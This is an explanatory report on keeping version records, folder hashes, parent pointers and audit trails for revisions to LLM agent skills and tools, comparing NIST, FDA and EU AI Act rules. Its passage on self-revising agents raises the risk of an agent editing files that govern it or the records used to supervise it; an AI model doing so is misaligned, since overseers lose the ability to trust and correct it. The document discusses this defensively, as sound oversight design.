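# Version records and audit trails for revisions to LLM agent skills and tools

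## Agent skills, tools and what it means to revise them

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and calling other programs. Its behavior depends partly on the model, which changes only when a developer trains a new one, and partly on ordinary files outside the model, which anyone with the right access can edit quickly. Some of these files are skills, which are written procedures for a kind of task. Others define tools, which are functions the agent can call. A revision turns one version of a skill or tool into another.

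Many revisions are small, but a small revision can have large effects. A sentence that fixes refunds for one group of customers may break them for another, or cause the agent to contact a new outside service. Version records and audit trails exist so that people can find out what an edit did, preferably before it does harm. To keep these records well, people first need to know which files affect the agent's behavior and how the contents of those files reach the model.

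### The harness and its tools

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The harness is the software around it that supplies its tools, manages its context (the text the model receives at a given step) and runs its loop of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness with a Claude model inside.

*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for an agent harness. It must run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, give the model tools, and control what enters and leaves the context. It must also have at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. An agent harness works during the task itself, unlike a test harness, the older programming term for scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions.

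A new release of the harness can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) identifies three causes: changes to which tools are available, how the harness manages context, or when the loop ends.

The model receives only a tool's name, its description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments a call may carry. A weather tool might have the name "get_weather", a one-line description and a schema with one required argument, the location. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces a call with that name and "New York" as the argument. The harness passes the call to the tool's program and adds the result to the context. The model doesn't receive the program's code, so its choice of tool depends mostly on the description.

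Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as a replacement for custom connections between each AI application and each data source. A server offers tools, and a client inside the harness requests the list and calls tools as needed. When the MCP project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

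Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients, but the notice indicates only that the list has changed. The client has to fetch the list again and work out the difference. If the server's owner rewrites the code behind a tool but leaves its name, description and schema alone, the list stays the same and there is no change to announce.

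### How a skill reaches the model

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. Anthropic published the common format as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a short header containing the skill's name and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in free-form text. Authors can add subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates. A version number is optional and has no field of its own.

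An agent may have many skills installed, and their full text would crowd the context. Harnesses therefore load skills in stages, a design called progressive disclosure. At startup the model gets only each skill's name and description, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). If a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads the body of its SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. It then loads bundled files only if the task needs them.

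Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates the stages with a skill for PDF documents. When a user's request arrives, Claude already has the skill's one-paragraph description in its context. It runs a command to read SKILL.md, which mentions another file, forms.md, with instructions for filling in forms. Claude opens forms.md because this task involves a form. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

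How many runs an edit affects depends on when the edited text loads. A new description enters every session, including those that have nothing to do with PDFs, and it can make the agent pick the skill more often or stop picking it. An edit to the body affects only the runs that activate the skill, and an edit to forms.md affects fewer still. A changed script can alter the outcome of a run even if the model reads exactly the same words as before. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation contrasts skills with CLAUDE.md, a standing instruction file that loads in full whether or not the task calls for it.

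An agent can also load a skill without following it. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the stored skill, its use in a particular run, and the resulting behaviour. They point out that in the PDF case, the file reads prove that the instructions entered the context, but not that Claude carried them out.

### Prose that acts like code

An agent that finds an outdated command in a skill may well run it, whereas a person who finds the same command in a manual usually notices and works around it. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) describe stale guidance as "executed rather than read" in *From Registry to Repository*, a study of skills in a public registry and in code repositories.

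A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, will typically reject a call to a function that does not exist. Skill instructions written in prose have no equivalent safeguard. A skill that sends the agent to a non-existent tool can pass validation, because the validator for the Agent Skills format checks the header and naming conventions but does not check what the instructions mean. Some scanners also grade the text for clarity. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), which draws on a collection of 145 skills, points out that none of these scanners runs the skill. Scanning therefore cannot establish whether an agent would find the skill when it was relevant, call the right script with the right arguments, or read the output correctly, or whether another skill in the same workspace would interfere.

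Running the text against test cases catches more problems, but a faulty line can still pass, as one did at Anthropic in April 2026. To make a new model less wordy, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness supplies to the model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, meaning cases that the agent handled correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. The line went live on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.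 The line was part of a system prompt, not a skill, but both reach the model as prose in its context. Anthropic also blamed the line's combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer who read it alone might have seen nothing wrong with it.

Skills are only partly like code. A well-written script does the same thing each time it gets the same input, while an instruction in prose only makes an action more likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Agent Skill Evolution* when they compared models' answers before and after maintainers added a rule. Skill authors can move a step from prose into a script to make it predictable and easier to test, but Gao and colleagues note that the agent then loses room to adapt the step to an unusual case.

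### What changes, and who changes it

The parts open to revision sit in different places, and a record that covers only SKILL.md will miss some of them.

| Part | Where it sits | What a change can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Skill description | Header of SKILL.md | When the agent picks the skill |
| Instructions | Body of SKILL.md and reference files | What the agent does once it has picked the skill |
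| Scripts | Skill folder | The result of a fixed step, often with no change in what the model reads |
| Tool description and schema | Tool definition, often on an MCP server | Which tool the model picks and what arguments it can send |
| Tool implementation | Program behind the tool | What a call actually does |
| Permissions | Harness settings, sometimes also the skill's header | Which actions the agent may take, and which need a person's consent |

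A skill's instructions can name a tool, but as Xia and colleagues stress, this does not grant permission to use it. The harness and the systems it connects to control that permission. The Agent Skills format has an experimental header field that lists tools for approval in advance, but support for it varies between harnesses.

Gao and colleagues examined changes to 256 skills that developers had apparently written for their own projects. In 61.6% of them, developers had revised the skill's operating instructions (its workflow, tool guidance or examples). In 43.1% they had changed the header, and in about 10% the environment setup or permissions. The sample gave equal weight to small and large changes, so these percentages are less reliable for skills in general. Additions outnumbered removals by about six to one. Some edits only replaced a command with one that works on more machines.

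The most familiar person to revise a skill is its maintainer. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for research agents, the maintainers revise skills in response to their own use, community comments and outside contributions. People who copied a skill earlier may never get the improvement. Gao and colleagues found that, of 1,295 copied skills with no local edits, 40.2% had an original that had changed since it was copied.

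Vendors can alter an agent even when its owner has edited nothing. A company that runs an MCP server can change a tool, and a company that makes a harness can change its defaults. The line about word limits was one of three changes that Anthropic traced that spring. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic wrote that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

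An agent can also revise its own skills. Anthropic advises users to ask the agent what went wrong when it goes off track with a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Researchers have already automated much of this. *VCE-Skill* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent attempts a batch of tasks with the current skill, and a second program (often another language model) analyzes the failures and proposes a rewritten skill. The rewrite is then tested on a separate set of validation cases, and replaces the current skill only if it meets the acceptance criteria.

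Almost all of these automatic edits change prose. Chen and colleagues collected changes made by three such methods in two task areas, and 372 of 400 changes in one area and 379 of 400 in the other affected the instructions. Developers' changes in public repositories were spread more widely across scripts and other files. The sample covers only three methods, but if the pattern holds, agents do most of their revising in the part of a skill where formal checks are weakest.

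### An invented example: the refund skill

The running example is an invented online shop whose customer-service agent has a refund skill, now at version 7. The skill's instructions are to look up the order, check it against the shop's return rules and send the order total to a refund tool. The shop keeps order totals in dollars, but the refund tool pays out in whatever currency the customer used.

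This works for a customer who paid in dollars. If the customer paid in euros, the agent still sends the dollar figure, the refund tool processes it as euros, and the customer gets the wrong amount. Nothing reports an error, because the tool's schema only requires a number.

Version 8 adds a currency check. The agent now compares the currency of the order total with that of the payment. If they differ, it calls an exchange-rate tool and converts the total before sending it on. The skill's description and the refund tool stay the same, but the exchange-rate tool is new to this skill. The revision therefore changes more than wording, because the harness has to allow a call that version 7 never made. The new text also doesn't specify whether to use the exchange rate from the day of purchase or the day of the refund, an omission that no validator would detect.

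### The version record, the audit trail and the run log

Suppose a customer in the invented example complains some weeks later about a refund in euros. Someone at the shop has to find out what happened and will need different kinds of information.

The run log records what the agent did on one occasion, including which versions of its skills and tools were loaded. Here it would show whether the agent activated the refund skill and, if so, whether it was version 7 or version 8, whether the agent called the exchange-rate tool, and what figure it sent to the refund tool. A list of installed skills cannot replace the log because, as Xia and colleagues note, only a record of the run shows which of the available skills took part in it.

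To find out what changed between the versions and why, the investigator reads the version record, the structured entry that describes one revision. The entry for version 8 would identify version 7 as its parent, the exact version the reviser started from (a number alone may not be enough to identify it). It would also include the added text, the new tool call, the reason for the change (failures on foreign-currency orders), the effects the reviser expected, any effects observed later, and who approved the change.

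The audit trail shows who approved a revision and when. It is the chronological and protected series of version records, approvals, deployments and rollbacks. A rollback is a return to the content of an earlier version after a revision proves harmful. The version record may also name the approver, but the audit trail adds the order of events. It would show whether version 8 was approved before or after it went live, and whether anyone had restored version 7 in the meantime.

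The investigation depends on links between the records. If the run log gives the skill's name but not its version, the shop cannot tell which entry applies to the complaint, however carefully the entries were written. Even with every link in place, the log shows only that version 8 was in use when the wrong refund occurred. To find out whether the revision caused the error, someone would have to run the same order through version 7 and compare the results.

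## What established change control requires to be recorded

Engineers traced faults to particular changes long before agent skills existed. Their method, configuration management, began in hardware production, and programmers were applying it to software as early as the 1950s. Security bodies and regulators later wrote parts of it into rules. Few of these rules mention agents, but they show which facts about a change other fields have found worth recording, and which ones they leave out.

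### Configuration items, baselines and four activities

A configuration item is a part of a system that people identify, change and track as a unit. It may be a machine, a program, a document or a group of settings. People choose how much each item covers. If the invented shop treats its whole agent as one item, fixing a typo in the refund skill produces a new version of the whole agent. If it treats every file as an item, it has to track which versions of SKILL.md, a script and a tool definition belong together.

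A baseline is an approved set of item versions that serves as the reference point for later changes. For the shop, it might consist of version 7 of the refund skill, the current definition of the refund tool, a particular harness release and the permission settings. When the shop approves version 8, the new baseline changes both the skill version and the permission settings, because version 8 also needs permission to call the exchange-rate tool.

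Configuration management has four activities. Identification means choosing the items to manage, naming their versions and setting the baselines. Control means deciding which proposed changes to a baseline go ahead. Status accounting means recording and reporting the current status of items and changes, including which versions are in use and which changes are waiting for a decision. Auditing means checking the system against the records to confirm that it contains the right parts and that they match their descriptions.

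If a team keeps its skills in a repository, version control software such as Git does much of the identification and some of the status accounting. It can't show that the files on the shop's server match the ones in the repository. If someone edited SKILL.md directly on the server, the repository's history wouldn't show the edit, and only an audit would find the difference.

### Recording the decision and the change

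The most general rules come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control CM-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organization to first determine which types of change it will control. The organization must then review each proposed change of those types and approve or disapprove it, explicitly considering security and privacy. It must document each decision, carry out the approved changes and keep the records for a period it sets. Because disapprovals are also decisions, the records should include revisions that never went live.

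The discussion of the control in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* describes a process that runs from proposal and justification through testing and review to a final disposition, but the control does not list specific fields to record. The process covers operational procedures as well as software, and unscheduled or unauthorized changes as well as planned ones. A skill is much like an operational procedure written for a model, so an organization that follows CM-3 would have trouble exempting skills on the grounds that they are only text. The coverage of unscheduled changes matters when a vendor edits a tool, because nobody in the organization proposed the edit.

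Control CM-4 calls for an impact analysis before a change. According to Open Security Architecture, this includes reading design documents and procedures to see how the change might affect existing safeguards, reviewing the effects on supply chain partners, and assessing whether the change requires more controls. An enhancement, or add-on to the basic control, deals with a separate test environment. For version 8 of the invented refund skill, the analysis would have to establish who runs the exchange-rate tool and what customer data the agent sends to it. It wouldn't necessarily cover whether customers who paid in dollars still get the right refund, because CM-4 deals with security and privacy.

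Control CM-5 requires an organization to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who has access to make changes. The discussion in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* allows only "qualified and authorized individuals" to initiate them. Enhancements on Open Security Architecture's page for CM-5 also limit who can alter a system in production, require periodic review of those privileges, and restrict changes to software libraries. A version record needs to cover both the reviser's access, which CM-5 governs, and the access that a revision gives to the agent, such as version 8's new tool call.

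US rules for medicines and medical products place more emphasis on the audit trail itself. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Section 11.10, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the records it covers, and the FDA must be able to review and copy it. The section also requires revision procedures for system documentation, which must maintain a trail of the documentation's development and modification in time order.

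The word "independently" means that operators can't write the audit trail themselves. The date and time of a change is therefore a computed field, derived by software, rather than a declared field, asserted by the reviser. But the audit-trail clause doesn't require a reason for the change. An entry showing that a certain employee replaced version 7 with version 8 at 2:05 on a Tuesday afternoon could satisfy the clause, even though an investigator couldn't learn from it what version 8 was for.

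Even this limited requirement met resistance. In its guidance on Part 11, FDA acknowledged concerns that some readings of the rules would raise compliance costs far beyond what the agency had expected when it drafted them. Audit trails and validation were among the requirements that caused the most concern.

### Approving one change, or a class of changes

Many IT departments sort changes into three types, following ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. A standard change is routine and low-risk and follows a pre-approved procedure, so each instance needs only a record. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, gets a faster decision from fewer people, who complete the documentation afterwards.

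At the invented shop, adding another sample order to the refund skill might be a standard change, provided the shop had defined that category narrowly and the usual tests passed. Version 8 would be a normal change because it adds a tool call. Withdrawing version 8 because wrong refunds were going out would be an emergency change, unless the shop had already approved a rollback procedure and could treat the return to version 7 as standard. The version record should include the change type, because without it an investigator who finds no individual approval can't tell whether someone skipped the approval or the change didn't need one.

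The size of a revision is a poor guide to its type. Replacing "may" with "must" changes one word of a skill but can make an optional check compulsory. A long new appendix that the agent rarely opens may have almost no effect.

The most detailed model for approving changes in advance comes from medical devices. A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the agency can authorize a set of planned changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain:

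- A description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also specifies whether software or a person will put the change into effect, whether every device will get it, and how often updates will come.
- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand.
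- An impact assessment compares the device with each change against the unmodified device, and weighs the benefits and risks of each. It explains how the planned tests address those risks, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

A table then links each change to the methods that apply to it. The plan has a title and a version number, a practice worth copying for standard changes to skills. Recording the exact policy that allowed a pre-approved edit lets a later reader check whether the edit fell within that policy.

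FDA's testing advice also carries over well. It recommends comparing a newly modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose the makers of a skill accept any revision that loses no more than one percentage point of accuracy, and ten revisions in a row each lose half a point. Each revision passes when compared with the previous version, but the tenth is five points less accurate than the original. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will make sure that a gain on one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss on another. For example, a device that catches more sick patients may start raising false alarms about healthy ones.

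If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not implementing the change. The manufacturer may test again if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. For skills, the equivalent would be a version record for every rejected rewrite, with its test results. This would help the next reviser avoid repeating a failed rewrite and show how many attempts came before the version that passed.

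The FDA says a plan should contain only a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. The agency will consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit their range. It reissued the guidance in August 2025. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the legal authority for such plans to an act of Congress.

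### When a change makes a new system under EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but its rules on changes mainly determine when a modified system needs a new assessment. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products. These systems must pass a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

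*Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* (European Commission) gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples, and treats the modified system as a new AI system. *Article 43.4* (myctrl.tools) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with the organization that already uses it. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

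CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, and its HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through vendor-provided settings. The code and training data stay the same, but more or different people may get interviews. Editing a skill is a close parallel. CERRE finds such cases ambiguous because whether a change meets the definition depends on which changes the first assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore make more changes without a new assessment if they define the first one more broadly.

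The first assessment serves as the baseline. CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems usually lack one because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose. An operator who builds an agent on such a system for a use outside the high-risk categories also has no baseline unless they create one voluntarily.

Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) must keep the run logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The closest thing to a version record is in Annex IV, which requires technical documentation to include the system's version, its relation to previous versions, and a description of relevant changes over its lifecycle.

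These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly from that date on, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator relying on this exemption would want version records that can show the system's design hasn't changed significantly.

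The same regulation lists agentic AI among the technologies that assessment bodies may apply to cover. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### The six items compared

The table compares these texts on six items that a version record for a skill or tool might contain. "Required" means that the text specifies the item. "Implied" means that complying with the text would normally produce something close to the item. "Omitted" means that a record could be complete without it. The FDA's guidance on change control plans contains only recommendations.

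| Item | NIST CM-3 to CM-5 | 21 CFR 11.10 | FDA change control plans | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Implied by the baseline | Implied, since earlier entries must stay visible | Recommended, through tests against the original and last versions | Required, as the relation to previous versions |
| Source of feedback | Implied by the justification | Omitted | Implied in part, by the triggers and data for retraining | Omitted for individual changes |
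| Expected benefit | Implied by the justification | Omitted | Recommended for each change | Implied for changes planned in advance |
| Possible regressions | Required for security and privacy | Implied by validation of the system | Recommended, with tests and acceptance criteria | Implied, since the provider must judge the effect on compliance |
| Permission changes | Implied by the impact analysis | Omitted | Omitted, though changes must fit the intended use | Implied if purpose or compliance changes |
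| Cost | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

None of the four requires a record of what a change will cost to run. They were written to protect patients, data and fundamental rights, and operating costs have little bearing on those aims. An operator who pays for every token has to add that item without an example to follow.

The source of feedback gets little more attention. The FDA comes closest in its guidance by asking what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or data drift. But the answer describes a general policy and doesn't identify the complaint or failed run that led to a particular change.

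Permissions are a more surprising gap. NIST has a whole control for the people who may alter a system, but it mentions an increase in what the system itself may do only as one possible finding of an impact analysis. That is not enough for a revision like version 8, though it may be enough for a payroll program that performs the same functions after most updates.

### Where agents fit badly

Agents can revise skills much faster than most organizations can review the changes. An automatic loop like the one Chen and colleagues described may produce several candidate revisions within hours. A review board that met weekly would either delay the loop or approve changes that had already taken effect.

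The FDA's form of advance approval depends on the manufacturer being able to list the changes. The operator of a loop that rewrites prose can't do that, but can still set the tests and acceptance criteria in advance, along with limits such as no new tools and no edits to the skill's description. The result is a modification protocol without a description of modifications, which is a weaker form of control. To compensate, the record of each accepted rewrite has to preserve the exact text, since nobody saw it beforehand.

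The effects of an edit are also probabilistic. NIST's discussion of change control includes testing, but a single successful run of version 8 would prove very little. If the agent skipped the currency check in one of every twenty runs, it would still complete ten test runs without a mistake about 60% of the time. The FDA's guidance handles this better than the other texts because it calls for statistical tests and a justified sample size. A skill's record should likewise include the number of test runs along with the result.

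Change control also covers who makes a revision. CM-5 refers to qualified and authorized individuals, and eCFR's text of Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their electronic signatures. An agent that rewrites its own skill can't take responsibility in that sense, and it needs write access to files that govern its own behavior. An operator could let the agent write proposals to a separate folder and allow only a different account to publish them. The audit trail should also come from software that the agent can't edit, so that the agent doesn't keep the records used to supervise it.

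The hardest mismatch may be that it is unclear how far the effects of a text edit reach. A developer can usually list the parts of a program that call a changed function, but no comparable list exists for a sentence in a skill. A new description can make the agent less likely to use another skill that nobody has changed, and an edit can do harm in combination with others, as Anthropic's line about word limits did.

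CERRE describes the same difficulty in a hypothetical hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now perform worse, because its makers validated it on the old distribution of scores. Neither system, judged on its own, has undergone a substantial modification. For agents, this is a reason to define the baseline as the whole set of skills and tools that load together, and to test a revision on some tasks it was not meant to affect.

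### Which rules bind an agent's operator

For most operators, these texts are only models. NIST wrote its catalog mainly for US federal systems, and agencies build their internal rules on it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025), for example, have sections on CM-3, CM-4 and CM-5. Private companies adopt the controls by choice or because a contract requires them.

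Part 11 applies to companies that keep electronic records under FDA rules, whatever software they use, so a drug maker whose agent edits manufacturing records would have to comply. The FDA's guidance on change control plans is not binding even on device manufacturers, who may take another approach that satisfies the law. But once the agency has authorized a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. The FDA warns that deviating from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and federal law prohibits putting such a device into interstate commerce.

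The AI Act's high-risk rules will bind providers and deployers from the dates above, and an operator can come under them unintentionally. In another of CERRE's cases, a company builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose AI system and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is not yet clear how the rules apply if an agent with access to a company's internal systems contributes to a high-risk purpose on its own initiative, although nobody deployed it for that. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such a case.

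Refunds are not among the Act's high-risk uses, so these rules would not apply if the invented shop revised its refund skill. If the shop did business in the EU and added one folder of text that gave the same agent a skill for ranking job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system.

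## Identifying a version and its parent

The record for version 8 of the invented refund skill has to name version 7 as its parent. That helps an investigator only if "version 7" always refers to the same files. A version number can't guarantee this, because a person or script assigns it and the files can later change while the number stays the same. Deriving the identifier from the files themselves is safer.

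### A hash over the whole folder

A content hash is a short string that software computes from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash, and two files that differ by even one byte are extremely unlikely to share a hash by accident.

A skill is a folder, so its hash has to cover every file inside. One way is to hash each file, list the hashes beside their file paths in alphabetical order by path, and hash the list. Suppose the invented refund skill has three files. The hashes below are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

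| File | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3f9a | b210 |
| references/return-rules.md | 77c4 | 77c4 |
| scripts/lookup_order.py | e05d | e05d |
| Whole folder | 91ab | 4c7e |

The bottom row identifies the version. The other rows show that version 8 changed the instructions but not the return rules or the script. People can still say "version 8" in conversation, as long as the record links that number to 4c7e and nobody reuses it.

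*Lock files*, from Skills CLI, a command-line program that installs skills, describes a similar calculation. The program sorts a project's skill files by path and hashes each path along with the file's content, so renaming a file also changes the result. The published code joins the path and content without a separator, so a folder whose only file is named "a" and contains "bc" would get the same hash as one whose only file is named "ab" and contains "c". Hashing each file first, as in the table, avoids this problem.

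The same skill can also have different bytes on different machines. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently, so a text file that passes between them may get a new hash even if nobody edited it. A Go library on pkg.go.dev converts all line endings to one form before hashing text. It also ignores all file permissions except whether a file is executable.

*PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a coding agent that saves functions from accepted programs as skills. It removes each function's built-in documentation, standardizes the names of local variables, and hashes the structure of what remains. Two functions that differ only in documentation or local variable names then count as one skill. Such a hash is useful for finding duplicates but too loose for a version record, because a model may read the documentation in a script and act on it. Even line endings can matter, since a shell script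 with Windows line endings may fail on Linux. A record should therefore identify a version by its exact bytes and use a normalized hash only to check whether two copies are equivalent.

Installers can also make a skill's file differ from the original. GitHub (2026) introduced a command, gh skill, that installs a skill and adds the source repository, the requested version and a folder hash to the header of SKILL.md. This information stays with the file if someone copies it elsewhere, and GitHub's *gh-skill-publish* removes the added lines before publication. The stored hash describes the source folder at the time of installation, so it doesn't change if someone later edits the installed copy. An operator therefore needs the source hash to establish where the skill came from, and a fresh hash of the installed folder to establish what the agent can load now.

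### What a number or a single file leaves out

Version numbers are optional for skills, and maintainers use them in different ways. All 163 skills in one release of *Scientific Agent Skills* have one, but its maintainers warn that the number records declared compatibility, not how carefully anyone reviewed the skill. An extensive revision can still count as minor if it doesn't break existing uses.

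Version numbers can also rise when nothing important has changed. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software engineering skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. Of these, 969 had only one version, while the most frequently released skill had 72. The researchers read the histories with many versions and found real development in some, improved documentation in others, and repeated releases with no substantive change in still others.

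A more serious failure occurs when two people start from version 7 and each call their result version 8. If a run log gives only "refund skill, version 8", a reader can't tell which one ran without the folder hash. Dates are not much better than version numbers, because *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that most changes to a skill fall within short periods.

Hashing SKILL.md alone would be enough for many simple skills, but it would miss changes to any other files in a skill's folder. *How Agent Skills Evolve* found bundled resources in 50.6% of skills and code scripts in only 14.6%. About 4% of skills had more than 20 changes, and 86.9% of these frequently changed skills came with other documents, scripts or project files. Auto-skill's *lock file* may not track changes to those files, because each entry has the path to SKILL.md and a single content hash.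 If that hash covers only SKILL.md, someone could replace every script in the folder without changing the entry.

### Parents, branches and merges

Each version record points to the version's parent or parents. The first version has no parent, an ordinary revision has one, and a merge has at least two. These pointers form a graph, which lets two people revise the same version separately and later merge their results. No version can be its own ancestor, because a parent has to exist before its child.

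Researchers and operators may create nodes in this graph at different points. In their study of 3,159 skills, Wang and colleagues use "revision" for the whole change between the first and last versions they observed, which may include several commits (saved sets of changes in a repository). That works for comparing the start and end of a skill's history, but an operator needs a node for every version an agent could have loaded. If agents load skills directly from a repository's main branch, every commit there that changes a skill creates a version. If they load only published releases, the commits between releases are drafts.

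The parent matters most when two copies have diverged. Rajiv Pant, a technology executive, describes a case in *Managing AI agent skills at scale* (2026). He had an installed copy of a morning checklist skill and a source copy in a repository. Within a week, the installed copy had gained steps for signing in to Slack and better handling of long threads. The source had gained a reorganized evening checklist and a dependency check. His installer detected the difference, printed a warning and overwrote the installed copy, which would have discarded the improvements there.

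A comparison of the two copies alone can't settle what to keep. Take the invented refund skill again, and suppose version 7 tells the agent to ask for a photo of damaged goods. One employee adds the currency check. Another starts from version 7 as well and deletes the photo request, because customers complained about it. The two files now differ in two places:

| Instruction | Version 7 | First copy | Second copy | Merged result |
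|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the currency | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| Ask for a photo | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |

Without the column for version 7, every row shows an instruction that is in the first copy and missing from the second, so nobody can tell an addition from a deletion. A merge that kept everything would restore the deleted photo request, while one that kept only the shared text would lose the added currency check. A three-way merge compares both copies with their common ancestor, version 7, and keeps each side's changes. If both sides changed the same instruction in different ways, someone has to choose between them.

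Pant's installer writes a small file beside each skill that records the exact commit it came from. An agent performing a merge can fetch that commit as the common ancestor and compare it with the two copies being merged. If the ancestor is no longer available, Pant advises keeping both copies and resolving the differences explicitly instead of guessing at the ancestor. This advice is especially sound for agents, because a language model could easily invent a plausible ancestor.

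Combining two different skills is harder. If the shop joined its refund skill and an exchange skill into a single returns skill, the new skill would have two parents with no common ancestor. A three-way merge would therefore be impossible, and a reviewer would have to treat the combined text as new. The record should also state whether either parent remains in use.

Either kind of merge can fail even when both parents worked. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested skills trained into a model's weights. Of 72 skills for tasks with digits, 70 would have passed a test on their own, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model had to use both in one call. The paper cautions that agent libraries mostly consist of text or code, so its results are a reason to test combinations of those skills but don't predict the outcome. A merge should get its own record and test results rather than inherit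 those of its parents.

### A rollback is a new version with old content

Suppose the invented shop withdraws version 8 and restores the files of version 7. The folder hash is 91ab again, but the history now includes the weeks version 8 was live and the decision to remove it. If the parent pointers used folder hashes, 91ab would be both the parent and the child of 4c7e, creating a loop in the graph.

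Each version record needs its own identifier, separate from the folder hash, and parent pointers should refer to that identifier. For example, if version 7 of a skill is restored after version 8, the restored skill becomes version 9. Its parent is version 8, and an extra field records version 7 as the source of the content. Versions 7 and 9 have the same folder hash, 91ab, so test results for one also apply to the other, as long as the model and tools are the same. Git similarly separates the tree hash, which depends only on a folder's contents, from the commit hash, which also covers the author, date, message and parent commits. This makes it hard to alter past entries unnoticed.

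The choice of parent affects later merges. If a colleague had improved another part of version 8 before the shop withdrew it, version 8 would be the common ancestor of the colleague's copy and version 9. The currency check is unchanged in the colleague's copy but missing from version 9, so a three-way merge would remove it. That is correct if the check was harmful, but it would surprise a colleague who expected the merge to restore it.

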